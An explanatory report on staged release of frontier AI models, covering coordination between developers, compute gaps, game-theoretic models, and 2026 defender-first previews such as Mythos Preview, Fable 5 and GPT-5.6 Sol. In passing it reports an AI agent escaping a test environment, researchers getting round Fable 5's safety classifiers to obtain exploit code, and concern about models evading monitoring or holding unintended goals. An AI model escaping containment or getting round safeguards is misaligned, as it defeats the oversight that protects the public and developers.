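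Developers differ in how willing they are to wait. Suppose four of the five each have a 2% chance of publishing and the fifth has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one publishes is then 54%. If the four careful developers kept a promise never to publish, it would fall only to 50%. If the fifth became as careful as the others, it would fall below 10%. A developer planning a staged release thus gains little from an agreement with like-minded competitors, though that is the easiest kind to reach.

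In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider groups in which any member can act alone and the result affects everyone. One of their examples is a team of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Even if all the members want what is best, they will judge the benefits and harms differently. The most optimistic member acts, so the group acts more often than it should.

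The 10% chance in the example could come entirely from honest mistakes. Suppose publication would do more harm than good, and each developer's estimate of the net effect has a normally distributed error. If the true net harm is 1.28 times the standard deviation of that error, one developer in ten will wrongly conclude that publishing is beneficial. With twenty such developers, publication is 88% likely. Halving their errors would reduce this to 10%. Four developers with independent errors could halve their error by averaging their estimates.

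Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members share their reasoning, or treat other people's restraint as evidence that they may be wrong. They also suggest deferring to the group, for instance by majority vote. In the example with five developers, a majority would favour publication less than 1% of the time. But giving every member a veto can block beneficial releases. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a beneficial release, at least one will veto it 41% of the time.

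The curse fits AI developers only loosely. They read the same papers and run similar tests, so their mistakes are probably correlated, and averaging would help less than in the example. Many also publish out of self-interest. A company that expects to gain customers by publishing weights may do so even if it agrees with everyone else about the danger.

### Who can keep or break the schedule

Those interests depend heavily on a developer's compute endowment, the amount of compute it owns, can pay for or is given.

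Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can train the strongest models first, so they can set a release schedule. They sell access to hosted models, which makes withholding the weights commercially attractive as well as cautious. Delaying hosted access is much harder, because customers may go to another leading developer. A long record of keeping weights private is therefore weak evidence that a developer would also accept a long delay before opening an API.

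A developer close behind the leader can match its model within months, and can release the equivalent before the leader's staged release is finished. The follower rarely has the best hosted model to sell, but it can attract users, researchers and investors by publishing its weights. If it waits, it may lose much of that attention, because a newer model could soon make its own look dated. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was short enough to avoid most of this loss.

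Withholding a model can also give developers who are behind a reason to publish their own, as it partly did for Meta and the group behind BLOOM. When Meta released a model of GPT-3's size to researchers in 2022, it wrote in its paper that restricted access had kept people from studying how such models work. The BLOOM group wanted more than a few industrial laboratories to be able to fully use large models.

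Universities, small companies and volunteers mostly depend on other people's weights or donated compute. They cannot undermine a staged release schedule alone, but a sponsor can give them enough compute to reproduce a withheld model, as Google did for the students who replicated GPT-2. Whether an agreement among developers lasts therefore depends partly on the companies that lend or rent out chips, even if they are not party to it.

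Some people who can't train a model themselves would misuse one. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into people with little skill or money, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored ones. They expected GPT-2's staged release to affect mainly the first two groups. Among honest researchers, the same delay most hinders those who can't train a model themselves.

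### What cheaper training does to the gap

As training gets cheaper, more developers can match an old model, but the leaders can also train a better one. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. They model developers as large compute investors at the frontier, secondary actors with substantial but smaller budgets, and compute-limited actors such as individuals and academic groups. They assume that each actor's spending stays constant, that efficiency gains reach everyone, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves.

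To apply the earlier formula for falling training costs, suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by a factor of three each year.

| Actor | Training budget | Wait if everyone trains their own model | Wait if the secondary actor publishes its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large compute investor | $1 billion | None | None |
| Secondary actor | $10 million | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
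| Compute-limited actor | $100,000 | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |

By the time the secondary actor catches up, the large investor can train a model that would cost $100 billion today. A new method can therefore help everyone without closing the gap between rich and poor developers. But a single publication removes the poorest actor's extra wait, which a staged release relies on to keep a capability away from most people.

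The gap between leaders and followers is far smaller in practice than in the table, since the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026.

Pilz and colleagues conclude from the performance effect that leaders, who usually reach a dangerous capability first, can warn governments and help build defences before it spreads. The researchers call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". Governments could use this time to prepare, for example by tightening controls on laboratory equipment, and leaders could use their stronger models to detect attacks made with weaker ones.

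A leading developer can warn others only about dangers it has noticed, and some may become apparent only after many people have used a model. Other dangers may arise outside the leading laboratories. AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and Pilz and colleagues think similar biological tools could play a crucial role in weapons development. A small, specialised team might develop such a capability before any large investor did.

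Even an early warning doesn't guarantee a defence. A better protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. Leading developers may also have little commercial reason to build defences for the public, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments pay them to do it.

The leaders' advantage can also shrink when performance on a task nears its ceiling. Once programs recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, for example, a larger training budget brought almost no further benefit, and poorer developers could catch up. At that point a leader can no longer stage its release by capability, because it has no substantially stronger version to release later, though it may still be able to run many more copies of its model for defence.

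### Fairness to researchers with little compute

A leading developer can use the critical period to share its model privately with selected researchers, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. This gives the selected researchers a head start. An excluded university group usually can't train a substitute, though a rich company can. Solaiman and colleagues warned that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with limited computing resources, and that developers should avoid conflicts of interest in commercial settings. A company might otherwise favour its customers or exclude researchers whose work could help a competitor.

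OpenAI negotiated its agreements in detail with each partner, which favours organisations with lawyers and time to spare. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, similar to how genetics researchers already share data. A single vetting would reduce the work of applying, especially for small groups that want to study each new release stage.

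More partners also mean more chances of a leak. If each partner independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with four partners and 39% with fifty. A hosted interface avoids most of that risk. It may also suit poor research groups better, since they do not have to buy hardware to run the model. But researchers who need to fine-tune the model or inspect its internal workings need an interface that allows it.

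Fair access could also lengthen the window. The groups behind Meta's model and BLOOM wanted large models for research, and some of their supporters might have felt less need to publish if OpenAI had offered better access to GPT-3. Better access would not have satisfied those who wanted models that no company controlled. Still, a developer should treat research access as part of its effort to keep others from publishing, not simply as generosity.

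### Why a rival might wait

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, who had both worked on GPT-2's release, and Gillian Hadfield argue that competition can push companies to spend too little on safety even if they would all prefer a more careful industry. They identify five things that make cooperation easier: trust that others will cooperate, a large benefit when everyone does, a small loss from cooperating when others don't, a small gain from exploiting someone else's cooperation, and a bad outcome when nobody cooperates.

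A simple game shows how these factors affect a decision to publish weights. The table gives one developer's payoff.

| | Rival waits | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 10 | 0 |
| Developer publishes | 7 | 4 |

Waiting is better if the developer thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to wait. If there were five rivals and waiting paid off only when all of them waited, the developer would need to think each was about 89% likely to do so. If waiting alone were worth 3 instead of 0, perhaps because the developer could still sell hosted access, the threshold with one rival would fall to 25%. But if publishing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, publishing would be better whatever the rival did, so no amount of trust would justify waiting.

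Developers with unequal compute may have different incentives to publish. A leader with a profitable API might wait if it trusted the others to do the same, whereas a follower that needs attention might publish even if it were certain that everyone else would wait. Better communication could persuade the leader to wait, but the follower would need another incentive, such as access to a leader's compute or a government contract that depended on delaying publication.

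Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommend correcting exaggerated beliefs about a race, doing joint research and opening development to more oversight. Joint work on safety tests seems especially useful for staged release, because developers that trust the same test are less likely to disagree about whether a model is ready. Sharing a trusted test also reduces the honest errors behind the unilateralist's curse.

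More information about competitors can do harm, however. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. The danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know one another's capabilities. The model assumes that the first team to succeed gains an enormous advantage. Staged release has no single point at which one developer wins, but the finding is still relevant. Learning the size of its lead can let a developer wait if it is a year ahead, but may make it hurry if a rival is only a week behind.

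Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, studies when two equal firms release models that improve over time, if the first to release gets the larger share of the market. Each firm would like to wait for a better model but fears that the other will release first. In Qi's example, a model closes 63% of the remaining gap to the best possible quality each year, and firms discount future profits by 10% a year. A firm with no competitor would release after 2.4 years, at 91% of the best possible quality. If the first of two firms to release gets 60% of the market, the first release comes after about 0.7 years, at 51% of the best possible quality. If it gets 80%, the first release comes after about ten weeks, at 18%.

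Qi also assumes that better-developed models are safer and that a perfect one does no harm. This is reasonable for faults such as giving wrong medical advice, but staged release responds to nearly the opposite worry, that a finished model is dangerous because it works so well. The pressure to release first would exist without this assumption, since the firms in Qi's analysis ignore harm to others. However, Qi's case for a minimum quality standard relies on it, because a high-quality model for breaking into computers could easily meet the standard.

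Qi concludes that a compulsory waiting period would backfire because firms would declare their AI models finished sooner and submit worse ones for review, during which they could not improve them. That does not appear to follow from the payoffs in Qi's model. A delay that applies equally to both firms reduces the payoffs from going first and going second by the same proportion, so neither firm gains a new reason to hurry. The AI models should come out later at the same quality. In a staged release, the developer can also keep improving the safeguards while it waits.

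The model's results for voluntary promises are more encouraging. Qi finds that they can sustain a delay if everyone can see them and detect when someone breaks them. A promise not to publish weights meets both conditions unusually well, since everyone can see when weights are published. But by the time a breach is detected, the weights are out, and the other developers can respond only by refusing to cooperate on future releases.

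Developers can also withdraw such promises before anyone breaks them. Qi reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay new models when its safety measures lagged behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. This claim is too strong for staged release, since even a delay of a few months can help defenders repair software. But a company might reason this way if it expected a competitor to release a similar model immediately, leaving defenders no extra time.

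Adding competitors makes the race worse in Qi's model, which creates a conflict between safety and competition policy. Having fewer capable developers makes a staged release easier to protect, but gives each developer more power over who gets to use AI.

### The proposals of late 2026

By late 2026 the leading developers were openly discussing the spread of capabilities and ways to slow down together. OpenAI expected models developed around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to the current frontier. It called the limited period when frontier AI can help defenders the "defenders window", a phrase from its president, Greg Brockman. This window is close to the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe, and a staged release is one way to use it.

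In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. Incident reports would be particularly useful to developers that stage their releases. If one company's early users found a new kind of misuse, another company could learn of it from the report and postpone its next stage. The reports would have less effect on a follower that had already decided to publish.

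On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did.

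Limits on capability resemble staged release in that whether the next step goes ahead depends on evidence. But they restrict how capable a model may become, not when other people get it. A company could stay below the limit and still publish the model's weights on the first day.

A limit observed only by the leaders would give the world more time before the next level of capability, but it would not extend the window for models the leaders had already trained, because followers could keep catching up. With a lag of four months, followers could match the leaders' best models well before a one-year pause ended. A universal limit would avoid this, but it would act like the performance ceiling in Pilz and colleagues' model. More developers would gather just below it, and more of them might be ready to advance when it loosened. The leaders could probably still move first because they have more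 compute.

OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. It had paused the training and testing of its strongest models in September after an AI agent escaped a test environment. OpenAI said the pause had "a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence that the company was willing to wait than the proposal for shared rules, which, as Constantin notes, did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

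Pachocki had just published OpenAI's perplexity figures, and the company suggested using perplexity to measure progress. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Each company now knew more about the other's position, which could help both judge how long they could wait without falling behind. However, Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that this knowledge could also make a close race more dangerous.

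Kaplan thought pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, had serious faults as a limit, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises the objections. Loss does not capture gains from later training, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also alter their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with little effort. They might also shift effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

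*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives an idea of how much progress such a limit would miss. The capability scores of reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. If that also held for the leaders under a limit, a year's normal progress would take about 23 months (range 16 to 34). Ivanov doubts the result would transfer so directly, especially once companies had a strong reason to look for gains elsewhere.

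凤凰网 reports that Kaplan also wanted developers to track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first would be the most useful for staging, since users get the fully trained model. To decide whether to publish weights, developers would also need to measure what someone could make the model do by fine-tuning it. They would need to know how close the followers were too, which a comparison between two leaders cannot show.

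Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had already signed a broader agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The alerts could help a signatory decide whether to continue a release, but the agreement would still allow it to publish a model that another signatory was withholding.

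The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Google has enough compute to match any other leader, and Meta has published the weights of large models before. Without them, even a much stricter Call would have had trouble protecting a staged release. Suppose twenty developers are able to publish a comparable model, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. If ten of them promised not to publish and kept their word, the chance of at least one publication would fall only from 88% to 65%.

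## Releasing to trusted users first

A developer that cannot persuade its rivals to wait can still decide who benefits before they catch up. In a defender-first release, it gives early access to its strong model to selected users who can reduce the harm that attackers could later do with the same ability. Computer security suits this approach because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in the same programs. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, attackers can no longer exploit it, even with an equally good model.

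The approach works only if:

- the developer can tell defenders from attackers;
- attackers don't get the weights, or an equivalent model from someone else, in the meantime;
- defenders can find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed before the time runs out.

Vetting is easy when the users are Apple and Microsoft, but it gets harder as the list grows. Suppose a developer wrongly admits one attacker for every thousand organisations it approves. A group of 200 would probably include none, while a group of 200,000 would include about 200 attackers.

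In 2022, the weights of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after hosted access began. More people can use a hosted model without receiving the weights, but wider early access raises the risk of a leak when it means giving copies to more partners or letting more employees and cloud companies handle them. Stability AI lost only some time, since it intended to publish the weights anyway. If a developer had promised defenders a head start, a leak would end that head start and remove any safeguards that depended on hosting the model.

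Outsiders can also break into hosted accounts. If each organisation's account has an independent 0.5% chance of being broken into during the preview, the chance of at least one intrusion is 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. But the developer can close a stolen account, and it may notice the intruder's requests before they do much damage.

### Anthropic's Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The model was far better at writing attacks than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search for security flaws in their own programs and in open-source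 software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic expected the same abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, so the preview gave defenders time to repair software first. Anthropic also needed time before a wider release to build safeguards that could block dangerous requests. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less risky model.

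Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were that serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts 1,596 reported flaws, which must include less serious ones, and 97 confirmed repairs.

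Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. If a project can repair 20 flaws a month and reports jump from 15 to 150 a month, it will have 390 unrepaired flaws after three months, and attackers would have reason to steal the list. More people to write and test repairs would help this project more than a longer preview would.

The security expert Bruce Schneier found it odd that so few flaws had been repaired and objected that outsiders had to take the figures on trust (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security). Anthropic explained that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would put users at risk and that most repairs were not yet due under its usual 90-day limit. These are good reasons to keep the details private for a while, but doing so leaves Anthropic as the main judge of its own programme during the months when other developers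 might want to copy it.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) said that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet security requirements before getting access. Many worked in power, water, health care and communications, sectors largely missing from the first group. Anthropic now planned to shift its help from finding flaws to reporting and repairing them, so the preview had changed Anthropic's view of what defenders lacked. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

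In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one of three access tiers for security professionals, who can apply for the tier that suits their work. Its newest models now launch with similar tiers, making early access a lasting form of structured access for these users.

### Did the head start help?

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American firms that had access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they made public, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They published about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer than before to repair the flaws reported to them.

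This result is encouraging compared with the open-source figures. The two are compatible because a large company can assign paid staff to repair its own code, while a volunteer has to fit that work around another job.

Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra publicity about flaws. The share of the firms' published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from a starting level of 1.4%, relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so most of that fall could simply reflect the larger number of published flaws. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws and then 14 of 2,500, the share drops from 1.4% to about 0.6% even though they exploit just as many flaws. The result is good evidence that publishing more flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that it stopped them.

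The study also can't show whether customers installed the repairs. Anthropic chose unusually large and capable firms, and the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk checked the results against large non-Chinese firms, but had to end that comparison in May because Anthropic added unnamed members to the programme in June.

### The American government's part

The US government began to formalise its own role on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. An executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing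 it to "other trusted partners", and the government would help choose those partners.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the partners' stage, though news reports often described them as coming before public release. A model could therefore go to the government, then to the partners, and then to the public. The order puts no limit on the partners' stage.

The order also rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. A legal commentary published by Mondaq notes that the government had earlier considered 90 days. It also warns that companies may find the voluntary framework close to compulsory, because refusing could harm their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. Events later that month supported the warning.

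On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for an attack. This let Anthropic give everyone most of the model's abilities and reserve the riskiest for people it had vetted.

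A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built the robust safeguards that a general release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It later said it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. The work may have been finished in time, but outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards met the old standard or Anthropic changed it.

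Three days after the launch, the government issued a directive against use by foreign nationals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

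Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook's parent company, read an analysis of the Amazon research and likewise saw no risk beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If he is right, the government had halted a release over research that gave it little information about what the new model added. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were supposed to get it first, although they could still use Anthropic's older models.

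The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes these organisations as government-approved. The government lifted the controls four days later, by which time Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to its models and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious such a bypass is. A shared scale would be an improvement, because developers and officials had until then not agreed on the point at which to act.

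On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group had about 20 members and that the government had approved each one by name. OpenAI had strong reasons to agree, because the executive order's framework did not exist yet and the government had forced a competitor's model offline two weeks earlier.

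According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wanted to test whether its safeguards held back misuse and whether honest users could still finish normal work without unnecessary blocks and delays. Twenty chosen partners can answer the second question reasonably well. They're less useful for studying misuse, since the government approved only partners it did not expect to misuse anything. OpenAI relied on paid testers and automated attacks to study misuse, and had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time looking for ways to defeat the safeguards.

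OpenAI opposed making this kind of government approval the norm, arguing that it kept good tools from users and defenders. It expected a general release within weeks and began one on 9 July, after the Trump administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had run additional tests in the meantime, The Decoder reported. The clearest result of the preview was the government's approval for the general release. It is unclear how much the partners' experience changed the model or its safeguards.

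Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and offered it first to some cyber defenders. It planned to add trusted partners gradually through its Fairwind Program. It promised everyone else access as soon as possible but gave no date, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Google was also taking part in the government's voluntary tests.

Thirteen days later, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The early users were cybersecurity companies, according to Moon (2026) in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. It is not clear what Google learned from them, or whether those lessons could have led it to wait longer.

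| Model | First users in 2026 | Who wanted the restriction | Next step | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April: 12 launch partners and over 40 others | Anthropic | About 150 more organisations on 2 June | Thousands of flaws found, but few of those reported in open-source software repaired by 22 May; more help with repairs |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June: the public (Fable 5) and a few partners (Mythos 5) | Anthropic at launch, the government from 12 June | Some US organisations on 26 June, the public on 1 July | A new classifier; more harmless requests blocked |
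| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June: about 20 partners | The government | The public on 9 July | More government tests, then approval |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October: selected cyber defenders | Google, which also took part in government tests | The public on 10 November | Unclear |

The Sol and Carbon previews each lasted 13 days. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, so a defender who started on the first day of either preview might have fixed only the earliest flaws found by the time it ended. Short previews make more sense as a last check on the safeguards, or as a head start for defenders who already have people ready to write fixes.

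### A developer's choice or a state's request

A developer that voluntarily stages a release knows its model well and can change the plan quickly, but it also has commercial interests in the result. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and once their credits ran out, the partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. These interests give outsiders a reason to want independent tests, though the stated danger may still be real.

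A government can consider harm to people who are not the developer's customers, and it may know about threats that the company does not. It can also ask the same of every developer in its territory, so a cautious company doesn't lose business to a careless one. But the June events show how badly this can go without settled rules. Anthropic received a directive that took effect immediately and did not describe the danger specifically. In its 12 June statement, the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

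In a voluntary preview, a developer can widen access once it has answered its own questions. If the government has to agree, the developer must also find out what would satisfy officials, which is harder when the threshold is classified. Google's release of Carbon falls between the two, since the company announced the early stage as its own plan while the government tested the model.

### How long the head start should last

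In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. A policymaker chooses the defensive window, during which the bank has the AI model and the attacker does not. The policymaker also decides how much of the harm from a break-in the bank must pay for.

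That liability gives the bank a reason to use the window well. Gans shows that making the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than making it liable for all of it, even when the bank has a head start. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its software soon will hurry to break in first, so the bank may spend more on extra defence than the defence saves.

The attacker cannot respond this way while excluded from the model. A longer window therefore justifies liability at least as high, and if the window is long enough, the bank should bear the full harm. But a longer window also delays everyone else's access. If that access is valuable enough, a shorter window with partial liability can be the better policy.

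A simplified example without liability or a hurrying attacker shows when to withhold a model, stage it or release it at once. Suppose a bank has one flaw that would cost 100 if an attacker found it, and any attacker with the model finds it immediately. There is a 10% chance that nobody can repair the flaw. Otherwise, the chance that it remains falls by 30% each week the bank has the model. Wide access is worth b a week for the rest of the year. Releasing after w weeks is then worth

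b(52 − w) − 10 − 90 × 0.7ʷ,

while never releasing is worth nothing.

| Weekly value of wide access (b) | Best choice |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never release |
| 1 | Release after about ten weeks |
| 5 | Release after about five weeks |
| 40 | Release at once |

Withholding a system is best when the harm that repairs cannot prevent outweighs the benefits of wide access. Immediate wide release is best when those benefits are so large that even a week's delay would do more harm than good. Staged release is best between these extremes, and the trusted-only period should be shorter when wide access is more valuable.

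Better AI helps both sides search. Gans finds that this makes staged access the right choice in more cases but does not necessarily make the best window longer. In the example, if the bank did two weeks of repairs in one week, the best window at b = 1 would fall from ten weeks to about six.

Gans's policy results assume that the bank starts with little exposure to attack, but the users of 2026 often had a great deal. If a program has ten flaws and the owner has a 90% chance of fixing each one, the chance that at least one remains is 65%. A head start may still be worthwhile, because it can make an attacker's search slower and more expensive well before it makes a break-in impossible, but the developer should not expect the software to become safe on a particular date.

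*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of an AI system as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by committing to a release policy, which determines what access the other two get. It has to weigh their welfare against its own revenue. Including the lab as a player matters because the release date that suits the defender, or society, may not suit the company selling the system.

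### Who bears the cost of waiting

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced security tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. A hospital outside the group could not use Mythos Preview to search its own software for vulnerabilities, and a scientist whose work had nothing to do with hacking could not use the model either.

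Choosing the right members reduces this drawback. When Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a program, everyone who installs the update benefits, so giving access to a few such companies can protect much of the public. Another way to reduce it is to release the model to everyone with its hacking abilities blocked, as with Fable 5. However, the classifiers used for this also block some legitimate requests, including some from defenders without special access.

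Early access also concentrates power. Mosk found that it created a gap in software security between firms in different countries, and the same applies within a country if large firms get the model and their smaller competitors do not. Huawei and Lenovo did not have access to the model, so people who use their software, including those outside China, are no safer.

Independent researchers, who earn a fee for each flaw they report in a company's software, also lost some work at firms with Mythos Preview. Those who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were no less likely to stay active, so some of their effort moved to software at companies without the model. This was a useful side effect, but it depended on there being enough such software left.

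The post *Beware delaying public deployment* raises a different worry about concentrated power. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. A developer can use a withheld model to do AI research and build a stronger one, while the public judges AI by older products. If the withheld model has goals its makers did not intend, or serves only a few people, the danger may arise inside the company before anyone outside has seen the model. The post therefore recommends that developers who delay public release also slow development and internal use.

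Giving trusted users access first only partly closes this gap. They can warn others about what a model can do, but the post argues that limiting access to a few partners misses most of the benefits of wide use, such as public awareness and a broad range of people building defences. Its author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The post acknowledges that wide release has a similar problem. It lets rivals use the model for their own research or train on its answers, which could speed up AI development everywhere. It may also increase misuse in the short term. The argument seems to support oversight of internal use more strongly than immediate release. Outside testers could examine a model before its developer uses it for AI research, even if the public has to wait. This would slow companies' most valuable work, which may be why they find it easier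 to delay customers' access.

### Favouritism and pressure

Whoever chooses the early users can reward friends and punish critics. OpenAI had not named its 20 partners when the preview began, so outsiders could not check whether they were the best-placed defenders. The government that approved the partners was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. A company that needs the same officials' permission to release its next model has a reason to hold back criticism, whether or not they acted against Fable 5 out of hostility.

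There is sometimes a good reason to keep users' names secret, since attackers may use a published list to choose targets. The organisation running a preview can still publish its selection criteria, explain refusals to applicants and let an independent body hear complaints. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and government might eventually be the best organisation to run large security projects like Glasswing.

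Government access needs similar limits. The NSA protects American systems but also gathers foreign intelligence, so it could use up to 30 days alone with a new model to find unknown flaws in software and either repair or exploit them. The June order allows conditions on how the government may use a model. One condition could require the government to report the flaws it finds to the companies that can repair them.

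### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists staged access as an example of a safety measure for the most capable models. A developer might limit API access to vetted users at first and widen it based on monitoring results, or withhold the weights. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their legal duties. Under the code, developers decide whether staging suits a particular risk and how long each stage should last.

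Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, asks developers to assess, before releasing a model, how people might misuse it and to choose safeguards proportionate to the risk, such as limits on access. The International Center for Law & Economics objected that the draft's approach to risk was too restrictive and could harm open-source development. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to share that concern, because they cannot restrict a published model to trusted users.

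NIST has influenced staged releases more through its tests than through this draft. NIST's CAISI tested both Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6. In June, OpenAI could not have used the European code or the NIST draft to determine what result would end its preview. A developer could fill this gap by publishing, before the first stage, what it will test, what finding would delay the next stage, and who will decide.
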